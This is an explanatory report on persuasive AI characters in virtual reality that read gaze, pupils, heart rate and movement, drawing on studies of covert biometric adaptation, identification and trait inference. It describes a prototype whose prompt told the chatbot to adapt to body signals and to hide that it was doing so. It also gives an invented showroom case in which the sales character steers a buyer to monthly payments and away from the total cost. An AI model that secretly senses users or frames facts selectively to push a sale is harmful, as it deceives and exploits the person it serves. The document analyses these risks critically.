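# Persuasive AI characters in virtual reality with access to eye tracking and biometrics

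## What is a persuasive AI character that reads body signals, and how would it work?

A persuasive AI character in virtual reality is a computer-generated figure that talks with a headset wearer and tries to change what that person believes, wants or does. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the character's lines. The headset uses cameras and motion sensors for ordinary purposes such as drawing the scene from the right angle, and some headsets also measure where the wearer is looking and how wide their pupils are. If software passes these measurements to the language model, the character can change its arguments in response to reactions the wearer never put into words.

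Research on persuasive AI characters that read body signals in virtual reality has barely begun, and most of what we know comes from related work on text chatbots and older virtual figures. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a working version in *Sensed but Not Told*, where they fed heart rate and pupil size from a headset into a chatbot's instructions. Their 24 participants rated the chatbot more persuasive while the sensing stayed hidden.

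### The parts

A virtual reality headset holds a display in front of each eye and redraws the scene as the head turns, so that the wearer seems to stand inside it. This requires precise tracking of the head, and usually of the hands. Eye tracking was added later, both to save computation by drawing only the spot the wearer is looking at sharply and to let the wearer select things by looking at them. *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On* (Pero, 2026) describes the second use on a device that Meta will sell in 2027. After a short calibration, which involves looking at dots and pinching them, the wearer selects a menu item by looking at it and pinching two fingers together. Neither use involves persuasion, but a persuasive character could use the same eye-tracking hardware.

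Body signals are the measurements a VR headset takes of its user: gaze, pupil size, heart rate, voice, facial expression, and the motion of head and hands. Gaze data is the computed direction in which the eyes point, not the camera images of the eyes. Pupil size is harder to interpret because it changes with light as well as with arousal and mental effort. Few headsets measure heart rate. Wei and colleagues needed a specialised one, the HP Reverb G2 Omnicept Edition, which has an optical heart-rate sensor in its visor.

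The language model needs no special design for this. Before each reply, it receives a text prompt with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the developer can add a line of eye-tracking and biometric measurements. Other programs turn the model's reply into speech and animate the character's face and body to match.

The character serves the goal of whoever writes its instructions. That may be the wearer, as with a language tutor, or a shop, a campaign or the maker of the headset. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, uses the term "virtual spokespersons" for simulated people who deliver promotional content through conversation, and expects shops and restaurants to adopt them because they cost less than staff. Good language models run on expensive servers, and providers charge for every word, so somebody has to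 pay for each conversation, through a subscription or a corporate subsidy (UploadVR, *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs*, 2025). A company that subsidises conversations has a motive to recover the cost from what the character sells.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes, wants or does. A doctor who explains why smoking is dangerous is persuading, and so is a company that advertises cigarettes. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often by hidden means. Lying about a price is manipulation under almost any definition, while giving an accurate safety rating to someone who asked for it is not. People disagree about the cases in between, which include most persuasion based on reading body signals.

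On one view, an influence is manipulative if it would stop working once the target understood it. Secretly reading a user's body signals would then be suspect even if all the character's arguments were sound, and telling the user about it would solve much of the problem. On a competing view, an influence is manipulative if it exploits a weakness, such as tiredness or embarrassment, instead of giving the person reasons to weigh. Defenders of this view can point out that salespeople have always noticed customers glancing at price tags, and that few people would call this manipulative unless the salesperson misused what they noticed.

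The two views lead to different conclusions about a character that announces its eye tracking, says only true things, and waits until the customer's attention flags to make its hardest pitch. Under the first view, the announcement largely absolves the character of manipulation, while under the second it is still manipulative. Rosenberg also considers whose interests the influence serves, which neither view covers. He welcomes AI-generated content that works for the user's benefit but fears the same content when unregulated third parties use it. He regards propaganda and disinformation delivered by these methods as a threat to society, but not an AI agent that upsells customers. The definition above follows the second view, so concealment is a frequent sign of manipulation but not a requirement.

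### One turn of the conversation

The mechanism is easiest to follow through a single exchange, in which the character makes a point and the person answers.

The sensors record while the character's message plays and the person replies. In Wei and colleagues' prototype, the eye cameras reported pupil diameter 120 times a second and the heart-rate sensor reported one value a second. Each measuring window ran from when the chatbot's message appeared until the participant submitted a reply, so it covered both the reaction to the argument and the effort of answering it. A 30-second window yields 3,600 pupil readings for each eye and 30 heart-rate readings.

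Software then reduces the recording to a few features, meaning summary numbers that a model can use. Wei and colleagues used the standard deviation, a measure of how far readings spread around their average. For *n* readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with average *m*, it is

*s* = √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1) ).

They computed the standard deviation for heart rate and for each pupil, and supplied the person's resting averages alongside. This loses a good deal of detail. A pupil that widens by half a millimetre and one that narrows by the same amount can produce the same standard deviation, and the model can't tell from it which sentence set off the change. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for readers, keeps more of the detail. Its prompt contains the paragraph the user has just read, a list of the words the user looked at, with times, and instructions to find long fixations,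 returns to earlier sentences and skipped passages. The assistant uses the result to offer help, but a seller could give a model the same list with a different request.

The features enter the prompt together with an instruction, which matters as much as the data. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo, the language model in their prototype, to argue against the participant in at most two sentences, to infer the participant's state from the signals, to choose a tone, and not to mention that it was using signals. Before the main study, they tested how the signals and the instruction each affected the replies. Four researchers judged replies to 63 remarks that people had made with a raised heart rate. When the prompt held both the signals and the instruction to use them, the judges recognised an adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements. This fell to 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8%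 with the signals alone, which was no better than with neither. A character therefore needs an instruction to use heart rate, even when the data is already in its prompt. Wei and colleagues stress that the judgements show only that the replies looked adapted, not whether the model had guessed the emotion correctly.

The model guesses what a person is feeling or paying attention to at that moment, which is called a state inference. (A guess about something lasting, such as age or personality, is called a trait inference.) It uses the state inference to choose a tone and an argument, then writes its reply.

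The character then has to reply quickly. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one program transcribed the user's speech, a small language model on a gaming computer composed the answer, an online service voiced it and another program moved the character's lips. This took 1.47 seconds on average. In tests with 54 participants, deliberately lengthening the delay made the experience noticeably worse beyond four seconds. Waits of 4 and 6.5 seconds felt shorter when the character touched its chin and said "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon did not reliably help. Body signals should add almost nothing to the wait, because the headset collects them while the person is still talking and a computer summarises a few thousand numbers in far less than a second.

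The signals can also drive the figure's body directly, without going through the language model. In *Toward User-Aware Interactive Virtual Agents* (2024), Gunawardhana, Zhang and colleagues built a figure whose eyes, head and upper body respond to the user's own. A neural network takes eleven numbers describing the rotation of the user's head and two hand controllers and the position of the eyes, and returns 35 joint angles and an eye direction for the figure. It was trained on 112 minutes of recorded conversation between pairs drawn from just three people. Replies took about 6.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent on lip movement. That is too slow by Maslych and colleagues' measure, but it reflects the animation software of 2024 more than any lasting limit. A character built this way can adapt both its words and its eye contact and posture, but a transcript would record only the words.

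The last step is to measure the reaction: while the new message plays, the agent collects a new window of data and checks whether its features have changed. Even simple gaze data can reflect a change in the figure's behaviour. In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), users waiting for a virtual figure's answer spent a larger share of the time looking at its face when it filled the pause with humanlike behaviour than when a symbol marked the delay. Measuring the reaction creates a feedback loop in which the agent tries an argument, measures the response, adjusts, and tries again. Rosenberg considers this loop uniquely dangerous, an argument that needs to be assessed separately.

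### An invented example: the car showroom

In this invented example, a woman visits a virtual car showroom in a headset with eye tracking and a heart-rate sensor. A sales character stands beside a car and a panel showing its price, $38,400. The dealer has told the character to get a signed order today. They talk about range and boot space for four turns. In the fifth, the character mentions the price, and the woman says that it is a lovely car and she would like to think about it.

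| Invented readings | Turns 1–4 (average) | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of window | 22 s | 24 s | 20 s |
| Time looking at the price panel | 2.2 s (10%) | 9.1 s (38%) | 2.0 s (10%) |
| Separate glances at the panel | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of pupil diameter | 0.18 mm | 0.31 mm | 0.20 mm |
| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | 74 | 81 | 76 |

At 120 readings a second, the fifth window contains 2,880 gaze samples. The software compares each sample with the positions of objects in the scene, adds up how long she looked at each one, and writes one line into the prompt: price panel, 9.1 seconds, four glances, pupil variation and heart rate above this visitor's usual level. Her words were polite and vague, but with the extra line, the model infers that she likes the car and worries about the cost. It picks a relaxed tone and has the character remark that most people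 spread the payments, which would come to about $636 a month.

The monthly figure is correct for a six-year loan at 6% interest, but the character doesn't mention that the visitor would pay roughly $45,800 in total. In the sixth turn, her gaze drifts back to the car and she asks about colours. The agent takes this as evidence that talking about monthly payments relieved her worry, so it stays on that subject. If she had kept looking at the panel, it could have offered a discount or shown her a more expensive model to make this one look cheap.

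It is hard to say whether the character manipulated her. It said nothing false, but the measurements showed when she was weighing the cost, and its reply drew her attention away from the cost at that moment. If the character had been told to find her a car she could comfortably afford, the same 9.1 seconds would have been a reason to show her a cheaper one.

The inference could also be wrong. Pupils narrow each time the eyes land on a white panel in a dim showroom, so four glances would raise the standard deviation without any emotion. The visitor may have kept looking back because the print was small. The character would then have answered a worry the visitor did not have, and the calm readings in turn 6 would still have looked like success.

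### Adapting to one person and learning from many

The showroom character adapts within a single conversation, so it has little to learn from. The 96 conversations in Wei and colleagues' study lasted six to eight minutes each and contained 622 chatbot turns, or about six and a half per conversation, which is too few to find out by trial and error what works on a stranger. Such an agent therefore relies on what its language model learned in training about how worried or bored people behave, and on guessing correctly that this person is worried or bored.

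Learning across many users works differently. Suppose the dealer's software logs, for every conversation, the features *x*, the tactic *a* that the character tried and the outcome *r*, which is 1 if the visitor ordered a car and 0 otherwise. The software uses this log to estimate the expected outcome of each tactic for each pattern of features, written E[*r* | *x*, *a*]. It then mostly uses the tactic with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case the estimate is wrong. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Websites have long used the method to choose headlines and advertisements.

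Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among visitors who glance at the price at least three times in a turn, 14% order a car after hearing about monthly payments and 9% after hearing about the warranty. The software would need about 640 conversations per tactic to detect this difference by the usual statistical standard (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). A chain of showrooms that sees a hundred such visitors a day would have enough data in just under two weeks.

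The calculation never uses the name of an emotion. People might glance repeatedly at the price because they are anxious, keenly interested or struggling to read small print. As long as the software assigns the tactics at random within the group, the comparison between 14% and 9% is valid for that group, whatever its members have in common. The well-known objection that pupils and heart rate do not reliably identify emotions is therefore strong against the first kind of adaptation but much weaker against the second.

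The second kind needs signals that help predict *which* tactic works on whom. If talk of monthly payments sells more cars to everybody, the software will learn that without eye tracking, and the body signals add nothing. It also needs an outcome that it can record, such as a sale. A changed opinion about immigration leaves no such record. A developer might settle for a substitute, such as the gaze leaving the price panel, but the software would then learn whatever moves the eyes, which could be distraction. Wei and colleagues' prototype adapted only within conversations, so their results do not directly show what a system trained on thousands of users could do.

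### What exists in December 2026

AI characters for headsets are already on the market in limited form. Horizon Worlds is Meta's social platform, where people visit 3D worlds built by other users. In September 2025, UploadVR reported, Meta let all creators on the platform add conversational characters that run on its Llama 4 model, though only adults in the United States could talk to them. A creator writes the character's name, backstory, instructions and limits. Scripts can send it information about events, such as the visitor picking something up, and give it a reason to speak. Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools*, a 2025 post for developers, promised embodied characters that respond to the player's voice in both headset and phone versions of a world. Its example was Fin, an AI shopkeeper in a fishing game.

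The platform's future in headsets then became doubtful. On March 17, 2026, Meta announced that Horizon Worlds would leave its Quest headsets on June 15, but it partly reversed the decision about a day later (Ahmad, 2026, *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash*). UploadVR's *Meta Backtracks, Will Keep Horizon Worlds VR Support "For Existing Games"* (2026) reports that worlds built on the older software will keep working in headsets "for the foreseeable future", while Meta puts most of its effort into phones and brings no new games to the headset version. By November, Meta had begun removing Horizon Worlds from its headset companion app. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports that most of it will move to a separate app for mobile games called Horizon Create.

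Horizon Worlds still runs in headsets as a legacy product. Creators added the 2025 characters with the desktop editor, and worlds made with that editor appear to belong to the older software that Meta kept. It is unconfirmed whether the characters still answer headset users in December 2026.

Eye tracking is spreading. Meta's main headset, the Quest 3, doesn't have it, but *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) lists four eye-tracking cameras and face tracking for the new Meta VR Glasses. The glasses weigh about 100 grams, connect by cable to a pocket-sized computing unit, and support all Quest 3 content. Valve's Steam Frame, at $1,059, has two eye-tracking cameras and no face tracking. Apple's Vision Pro relies on gaze for its basic controls. Among devices that run Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, Samsung's Galaxy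 XR tracks the eyes but, judging by Heaney's comparison, the Xreal Aura glasses do not.

The speaking figure is also improving. Meta's Hologram feature generates a realistic moving likeness of a caller, and its first version works from the sound of the voice alone. Heaney (2026) reports in *Hologram* that when he tried it at a Meta event, he mistook the result for ordinary camera video for the first few seconds. Meta has announced Hologram for calls between real people, but a system that turns a live voice into a convincing face could in principle do the same with a synthetic voice. Lip movement was the step that delayed Gunawardhana and colleagues' figure in 2024.

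No publicly known product combines body signals with persuasion. Wei and colleagues built a laboratory prototype that did, but they left out a visible figure because people's social reactions to a face would have made the comparison harder to interpret. Gunawardhana and colleagues' figure follows the user's eyes but isn't designed to persuade. Meta says its Horizon characters respond to speech and scripted events, and doesn't mention gaze or pupils. To combine these features in a consumer headset, a developer would first need access to the measurements, and each platform sets its own terms for that access.

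## What can gaze, pupils, voice and movement reveal about a person?

Researchers use headset recordings to identify the wearer and to infer their lasting traits or momentary state. Most privacy studies test identification and trait inference, but a character that changes its arguments while it talks depends mainly on inferring momentary states, such as a customer's hesitation over a price.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Height helps to identify people because it stays the same from week to week, which also means it can't show whether the last argument worked. A program that identifies people can also average over many minutes of recording, while a character has to judge a single turn of perhaps 20 seconds. Correct answers are also harder to obtain for a customer's reactions. Researchers can get a wearer's identity from an account name and her age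 from a questionnaire, but nobody has a record of when a customer wavered, and asking her would interrupt the conversation.

### Gaze

An eye tracker films the eye under infrared light, and software works out from the images where the eye is pointing. Gaze alternates between fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, when it jumps quickly to another. Software usually tells them apart by speed. In *Examining the Role of LLM-Driven Interactions on Attention and Cognitive Engagement*, Özdel, Sarpkaya and colleagues recorded 19 people in a virtual lesson whose teacher and classmates all ran on ChatGPT-4o. They counted a fixation when the gaze moved at less than 30 degrees a second and the head at less than 7 degrees a second, for 100 to 500 milliseconds. People make several fixations a second, so a shift of attention can show up before an AI character has finished its sentence.

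Headset eye trackers are typically accurate to 2 or 3 degrees, according to *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026). At two metres, that is an error of 7 to 10 centimetres. A program could tell that the visitor in the invented car showroom was looking at the price panel, but probably not which digit she was reading.

Gaze is a good guide to what a person is looking at but a poor guide to why. People look longer at things that are in small print, moving, unfamiliar or just mentioned by the character. Researchers have nevertheless used fixations to infer mental workload, personality, emotional reactions, neurological conditions and preferences. Maynard and colleagues note that all the studies they list took place outside virtual reality, but argue that the findings carry over because visual attention works the same way in a headset. That is plausible for the direction of an effect but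 less so for the accuracy, since a headset wearer turns the head and has objects on every side.

Many of the effects are also tiny. Özdel and colleagues found that the average fixation during a physics lesson lasted 233 milliseconds when the AI classmates asked questions and 228 when they kept quiet. The difference was statistically significant because the study recorded so many fixations. But individual fixations varied with a standard deviation of about 100 milliseconds, and a 20-second turn contains at most about 80 of them. The average for one turn would therefore have a standard error of about 11 milliseconds, twice the size of the effect, so a character could not detect it.

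The share of time that participants spent looking at the teacher and the board changed far more, from 60% to 72%. Knowing which object the wearer is looking at is therefore likely to be more useful to a persuader than the fine timing of eye movements. Hassanin, Fu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the data that virtual shops can collect. They cite an earlier experiment that used eye tracking in virtual reality to tell shoppers who wanted something specific from those who were just exploring, a distinction that a sales character could use immediately.

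### Pupils

Light has by far the largest effect on the pupil. The pupil narrows within a fraction of a second when the scene brightens, and its diameter can range from about 8 millimetres in darkness to 2 in bright light. Mental effort and arousal widen the pupil, but usually by less than half a millimetre, and this response takes a second or two to peak. In ordinary conversation the character will have spoken several more words by then, so responses to neighbouring phrases overlap.

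Pupil dilation does not distinguish liking from dislike. The nervous system widens the pupil as part of a general preparation for action, whether a person wants something or fears it. A visitor who loves a car, one who is appalled by its price and one who is calculating the monthly payments in her head can all show the same dilation. At best, a wide pupil is evidence that something mattered to the person or took mental effort.

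A headset has one advantage over a laboratory camera here. It shuts out most of the light in the room, and its software sets the brightness of every pixel. A developer could begin by showing the wearer a series of grey screens and recording the pupil's diameter at each, which gives a personal curve *f*. If *L*(*t*) is the recent brightness around the point of gaze and *d*(*t*) is the measured diameter, the part that light does not explain is

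*r*(*t*) = *d*(*t*) − *f*(*L*(*t*)).

Suppose the showroom visitor's pupils measure 4.0 millimetres in the dim hall and she then looks at the white price panel. Her curve predicts 3.4 millimetres at that brightness, but the tracker measures 3.6. Her pupils have narrowed by 0.4 millimetres, but they are still 0.2 millimetres wider than the brightness alone would make them, which would fit effort or arousal. A program that didn't correct for brightness would treat the narrowing as a sign of less effort or arousal.

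The correction is only partial because an error of 0.2 millimetres in the curve would erase the result, and many things can cause an error that large. Pupils narrow when the eyes converge on something close, drift in size as people tire, and look smaller to the camera when the eye turns away from it. Their response to light also depends on how long the eye has had to adapt and on which part of the retina the light strikes. Glasses with transparent lenses lose most of the advantage because they let in light that the software doesn't control.

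Özdel and colleagues used a simpler method, dividing each pupil diameter by the diameter measured during a one-second baseline. This corrects for differences in people's pupil size, but not for changes in brightness after the baseline. In the physics lesson, the adjusted diameter averaged 0.59 when the AI classmates asked questions and 0.51 when they didn't. Participants also rated their workload higher when the classmates asked questions, at 60.5 out of 100 compared with 41.7. In a lesson on the history of video games, questions made no significant difference to either measure.

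But the pupils were wider in the video-game lesson (0.64 and 0.62), although participants rated it as less demanding on average. Pupil size tracked effort reasonably well within a single lesson, but anyone who used it to decide which of the two lessons was harder would have picked the wrong one. The lessons used different slides, and a difference in brightness could account for the reversal. A character that shows someone a dark car and then a white brochure would face the same problem several times in one conversation.

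Researchers have yet to work out how to measure attention from the eyes during live conversation. *A Theory-Informed Roadmap Towards Multimodal Ocular-based Attention Metrics for Conversational VR* (Widera, Kuhlen and Bönsch, 2026), a poster, proposes combining gaze, blinks and pupil size into a measure of how closely someone is following a dialogue, including whether they are tired or their mind is wandering. It lists robust pupil calibration as the first stage of the remaining research and telling the overlapping signals apart as the second.

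### Heart rate, voice, face and movement

An optical heart-rate sensor shines light into the skin and detects the pulse. Heart rate rises with arousal, but also with standing up, laughing, coffee and a warm room. Speaking also affects heart rate because it changes breathing. Heart rate responds over several seconds, so a reading reflects a whole conversational turn and can rarely be linked to a particular phrase.

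Many stress studies instead use heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats. At rest these differences are tens of milliseconds, so the one value per second that Wei and colleagues got from their headset is too coarse to measure them. Hassanin and colleagues note that most consumer headsets need a separate accessory to measure heart rate.

Voice is much easier to obtain, because a talking character needs a microphone anyway. Software can measure pitch, loudness, speed and pauses alongside the words. Hassanin and colleagues list personality, psychological state, health and socioeconomic status among the things researchers have tried to infer from recordings. A cold, a noisy room, a second language or a lifelong habit of hesitating can all make these inferences wrong. Voice is also less useful for persuasion because people are mostly silent while the character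 makes its case, so voice data comes only afterwards, whereas eyes and pupils supply data during the argument.

Face tracking uses cameras inside the headset, usually to animate the wearer's avatar. On the Meta Quest Pro, apps receive 64 numbers describing movements such as a raised chin or a sideways jaw, but no pictures. Faces react quickly, but people also control them well, for example when they smile out of politeness. Talking also moves the mouth, whatever the speaker feels.

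Head and hand movement is the one signal that every headset records, about 90 times a second on current devices. A character can immediately learn something from a nod, a step back or a turn towards the exit. Much of the rest of the signal reflects whether the person is sitting or standing and the task the app sets. Hassanin and colleagues report that researchers have also recovered speech from the vibrations it causes in a headset's motion sensors.

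### Identifying people by how they move

Movement has proved the most revealing signal for identifying people. An early study had 511 people stand and watch 360-degree videos, then identified individuals among them with 95% accuracy. In 2023, Nair and colleagues studied identification at a much larger scale in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, and found that changing users' names and avatars did little to hide their identity. The same group built a game that revealed 25 personal attributes of its players without their noticing, and later inferred about 40 from people who played a single commercial game.

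Research has grown quickly since. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality*, found 34 relevant papers published before August 2022 and 100 more by July 2026. The largest collection of recordings they mention covers 105,000 users and was built from files that players had uploaded publicly. They also stress that another user can film an avatar and estimate the movements of the person behind it, without breaking into any system.

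High accuracy figures often come from favorable test conditions. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which accuracy was 89% to 95% within a single session but only 42% a week later. The paper's own data are closer to the situation of a talking character, because they come from 232 students in small-group discussions, recorded for about 30 minutes a week over eight weeks, a total of 764 hours. Identification became harder as the gap between recordings grew. Short samples from several days worked better than one long sample, presumably because a person's habits can't be separated from the effects of their mood or chair that day using only one recording.

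A character can also prompt the movements it needs to identify someone. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment with five people in which another user asked them to throw a ball, or waved so that they would wave back, and then identified them from their movements. A conversational agent could do the same during an ordinary conversation.

Identification would help a persuasive character mainly by linking a person to records of earlier sessions. The character could recognise a returning customer who uses a new name and look up which arguments worked last time. It could also retrieve the customer's usual pupil size and heart rate, which it needs as a baseline for inferring their current state. Where people log in, a company can get the same information more easily from their accounts.

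### Inferring traits: VR ProfiLens

*VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of trait inference. Its 20 participants were aged 20 to 40, all had academic interests in computing or electrical engineering, and each used ten popular apps on a Quest Pro. Two of the apps were social (Rec Room and VRChat) and two were flight simulators (DCS World and X-Plane 11). The others were Job Simulator, Tabletop Simulator, Gorilla Tag, Beat Saber, No Man's Sky and the archery game Elven Assassin. All ten are consumer products, whereas much of the earlier work used games that researchers had designed to extract information.

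The recordings came from four groups of sensors, which tracked head and controller motion, hand joints, facial expression and eye gaze. They did not include pupil size, voice or heart rate. Each person supplied five to six minutes per sensor group in each app, or three or four hours in all, and answered a survey on 48 attributes. Jarin and colleagues kept the 29 attributes with sufficiently varied and complete answers. They cut the recordings into one-second blocks and summarised each block with five statistics, including the maximum and average. They then trained programs on data from some participants and tested the programs on data from others.

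The results are F1 scores. If *P* is the share of a program's positive answers that are right, and *R* is the share of true cases that it finds, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The score runs from 0 to 1, shown below as 0 to 100. The programs did best on gender, height, reaction time, stress and whether people described themselves as organised. They did badly on marital status and arm length, and motion and face data were of little use for predicting whether someone was an introvert.

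A score of 80 or 90 needs to be compared with what a program could score without using any data. If a share *q* of participants belongs to the larger group, a program that always answers with that group is right a share *q* of the time and finds every member of the group, so it scores 2*q*/(1 + *q*). The table shows this baseline, calculated from the survey answers, beside the range of scores that Jarin and colleagues obtained across different types of app.

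| Attribute (larger group among those who answered) | Always guessing the larger group | Head and controller motion | Facial expression | Hand joints | Eye gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (55% men) | 71 | 65–94 | 65–78 | 61–87 | 55–66 |
| Anxiety (55% no) | 71 | 65–87 | 65–82 | 54–82 | 51–66 |
| Introvert or extrovert (53% extrovert) | 69 | 45–65 | 56–70 | 52–74 | 45–70 |
| Ethnicity (65% Asian) | 79 | 51–73 | 78–86 | 61–80 | 42–69 |
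| Stress (76% yes) | 87 | 81–90 | 82–94 | 72–90 | 46–69 |
| Organised or not (80% organised) | 89 | 70–95 | 76–97 | 67–90 | 48–66 |

Head and controller motion predicted gender well in Beat Saber, scoring 94 against the baseline program's 71. The most useful measurement was how high the headset rose when the player stood. Predictions of height to within five centimetres scored 100 in Beat Saber but only 44 in the flight simulators, where people sit down. The scores for stress and organisation barely beat a constant guess, although they look just as impressive. Only four of the 20 participants called themselves unorganised, too few to learn what unorganised people's movements have in common.

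The comparison assumes that F1 refers to the larger group. If the score were an average over both groups, always answering "organised" would score only 44, and the results would look much stronger. Jarin and colleagues don't specify which version they used. Either way, 20 people is a small sample for claims about personality or mental health. Miller and colleagues had more than ten times as many participants, and when they inferred gender and ethnicity from movement in group discussions, they found only small to medium gains over a baseline.

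Gaze scored lowest in almost every comparison, and adding it to motion and facial data changed most scores by only a few points. These results do not show that gaze data is harmless when a persuader has it, because the recordings contained the position and rotation of the eyes but not what the person was looking at. A character's software has the position of every object in the scene and can match gaze to them. The more intimate inferences in the eye-tracking literature, such as body mass index and sexual preference, also depend on knowing what was in front of the viewer.

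The stress scores also show how easily traits and states can be confused. Participants reported once whether they had felt stressed during the study, and that answer became the label for every second of every app. A program that scores well has learned to distinguish people who reported stress from people who didn't. It may not be able to distinguish a stressful minute from a calm one in the same person's session, which a character would need to do.

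People seem to worry least about inferences of their passing states. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about eye tracking in augmented reality. Respondents were less comfortable with data collection that could reveal their sexual preference or identity than with collection that could reveal stress or alertness. Yet knowing that a person is stressed or inattentive at a given moment is more useful for choosing the next sentence of a sales pitch than knowing their sexual preference or identity.

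### Reading a momentary state

Some psychologists doubt that anyone can read emotions from the body in the way many products promise. The best-known statement of this doubt is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on faces by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. People often feel angry without scowling, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke, so neither a scowl nor its absence proves much about whether someone is angry. The links that do exist vary between cultures and situations, so a program trained in one setting may fail in another.

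The review dealt with faces, but its argument applies at least as strongly to the heart and the pupils. A face can move in dozens of ways, while a pulse can only speed up or slow down, and anger, joy and climbing stairs can all speed it up. Even the richer facial data are quite ambiguous. When Jarin and colleagues grouped the Quest Pro's 64 facial measurements by emotion to help interpret their results, they counted the same two measurements towards anger, fear and sadness.

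An agent only needs to have learned which argument tends to work when a given signal appears; it doesn't need to identify what the person feels. The same applies to showroom software trained on many visitors.

Barrett and colleagues' point about variation between settings still holds despite this reply. A correlation found among engineering students in California may be absent among pensioners in Japan, in which case the agent would be acting on noise. A company that keeps collecting data from its own customers can check for this and adjust, but a language model relying on general ideas about what a fast pulse means cannot. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a headset can tell when its wearer is afraid, but it does not show that body signals are useless for persuasion.

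How useful a correlation is depends heavily on how common the state is. Suppose that people waver in 10% of turns, and that a detector catches 80% of those turns but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. In 1,000 turns there are 100 with wavering, of which the detector flags 80. It also flags 180 of the 900 turns without it. The chance that an alarm is right is

80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

The detector classifies 80% of all turns correctly, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. In a conversation of six or seven turns, the character would respond about once to a doubt the person doesn't have. If a second, equally accurate detector made independent errors, an alarm from both would raise the chance of real wavering to 64%. But pupil size and heart rate both respond to arousal, so detectors that rely on them will often be wrong together.

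A detector that is wrong this often can still be worth using. Suppose reassurance gains a seller *g* when the person is wavering and loses *c* when they aren't, perhaps because it plants a doubt. Reassuring everybody is worthwhile only if *g* is more than nine times *c*, since there are nine steady turns for each wavering one. Reassuring only after an alarm is worthwhile if *g* is more than 2.25 times *c*, since there are 180 false alarms for every 80 correct ones. An unnecessary remark that most people spread the payments probably does a seller little harm, so the detector may well be useful. It would still be a very poor basis for telling anyone, including the customer, what the customer feels.

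Inferring a person's state works better when the question is narrow. *Covert Embodied Choice* (Gordon, Curran and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it was possible to predict which of two cards a person was about to pick, and whether people could hide their choice if they tried. Participants sat at a virtual table with two cards in their hand and two on the table. They had ten seconds to decide which table card would complete a matching set, then three seconds to pick it up. The headset recorded gaze and head and arm movements, and a wristband recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweat.

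After either three or 22 of the 44 rounds, participants saw a warning that an adversary was tracking their behaviour and would try to predict their choice. From then on, a round counted as a success only if they made a match and the adversary failed to predict their choice. Success could add up to 25% to their $20 fee. Gordon and colleagues then trained programs on recordings from the ten-second decision period, leaving out the reach for the card. With data from 55 participants, the programs predicted whether a person would choose left or right with 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

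Participants tried various strategies to hide their choices and felt confident that they worked. Some became harder to predict, but a substantial share became easier to predict, plausibly because their new behavior was as consistent as the habit it replaced. For example, someone who always stares at the card they mean to reject is as predictable as someone who always stares at the one they want.

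The 80% here is more informative than the same figure in the wavering example, because each card is likely to be chosen about half the time, so a prediction of either is right about 80% of the time. The task also suited the programs because it had only two options, in known positions, and the decision had a fixed start and end. A change of mind about a political question has none of these features, though a shopper's choice between two cars on a showroom floor is fairly similar. Participants saw their results only after the last round, so they never found out which disguises had failed, and a shopper wouldn't either.

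## Does a character's appearance and behaviour in virtual reality change how persuasive it is?

The designer of a virtual character chooses its face, where it looks and how it moves. Researchers began testing whether these choices make a character more persuasive in the early 2000s, before language models could hold a conversation. In these studies, the choices have often changed how much people like a character and how strongly people feel that it is in the room with them. There is much less evidence that they change what people believe or do, and the best-known effect has been hard to reproduce.

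### The Stanford experiments

People tend to think better of someone who subtly copies their posture and gestures, which is known as the chameleon effect. Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, tested whether this also holds for a computer-controlled character. They put students in headsets and showed them the head and shoulders of a digital agent, which spoke for just over three minutes about a proposed campus security policy. For half the students, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it replayed the previous participant's head movements, so both groups saw natural human motion. The students it copied found the agent more persuasive and more likeable.

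The sample was small, and excluding some participants may have biased the result. Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, reports that 69 students took part and that the researchers left out eight who noticed the copying. Only the half who were copied had anything to notice, so presumably all eight came from that group of about 35 and none from the comparison group. If people who notice copying are also harder to persuade, leaving them out would make copying look more effective than it is.

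The agent copied every head movement without interpreting it. All headsets record head movement, so an app could do the same today without eye tracking or a language model.

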